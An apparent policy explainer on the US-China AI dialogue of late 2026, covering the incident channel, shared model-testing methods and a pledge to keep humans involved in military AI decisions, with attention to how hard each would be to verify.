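By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They hadn't announced any inspections or any limits on AI development.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to establish a China-US AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes another exchange in November and doesn't mention verification. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*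 (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but quotes a Chinese analyst who saw an effort to make relations more durable.

The incident channel could help governments tell faults from attacks by letting one government quickly ask the other what had happened, though it would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

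US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would give inspectors a common standard, but it wouldn't show that either country had tested the model it actually used.

After the presidents met again in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how this would work. This promise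 would be one of the hardest to verify, because a tap or power meter might show that a military computer ran a certain model, but not whether an officer had considered its advice or simply approved it.

IFP recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
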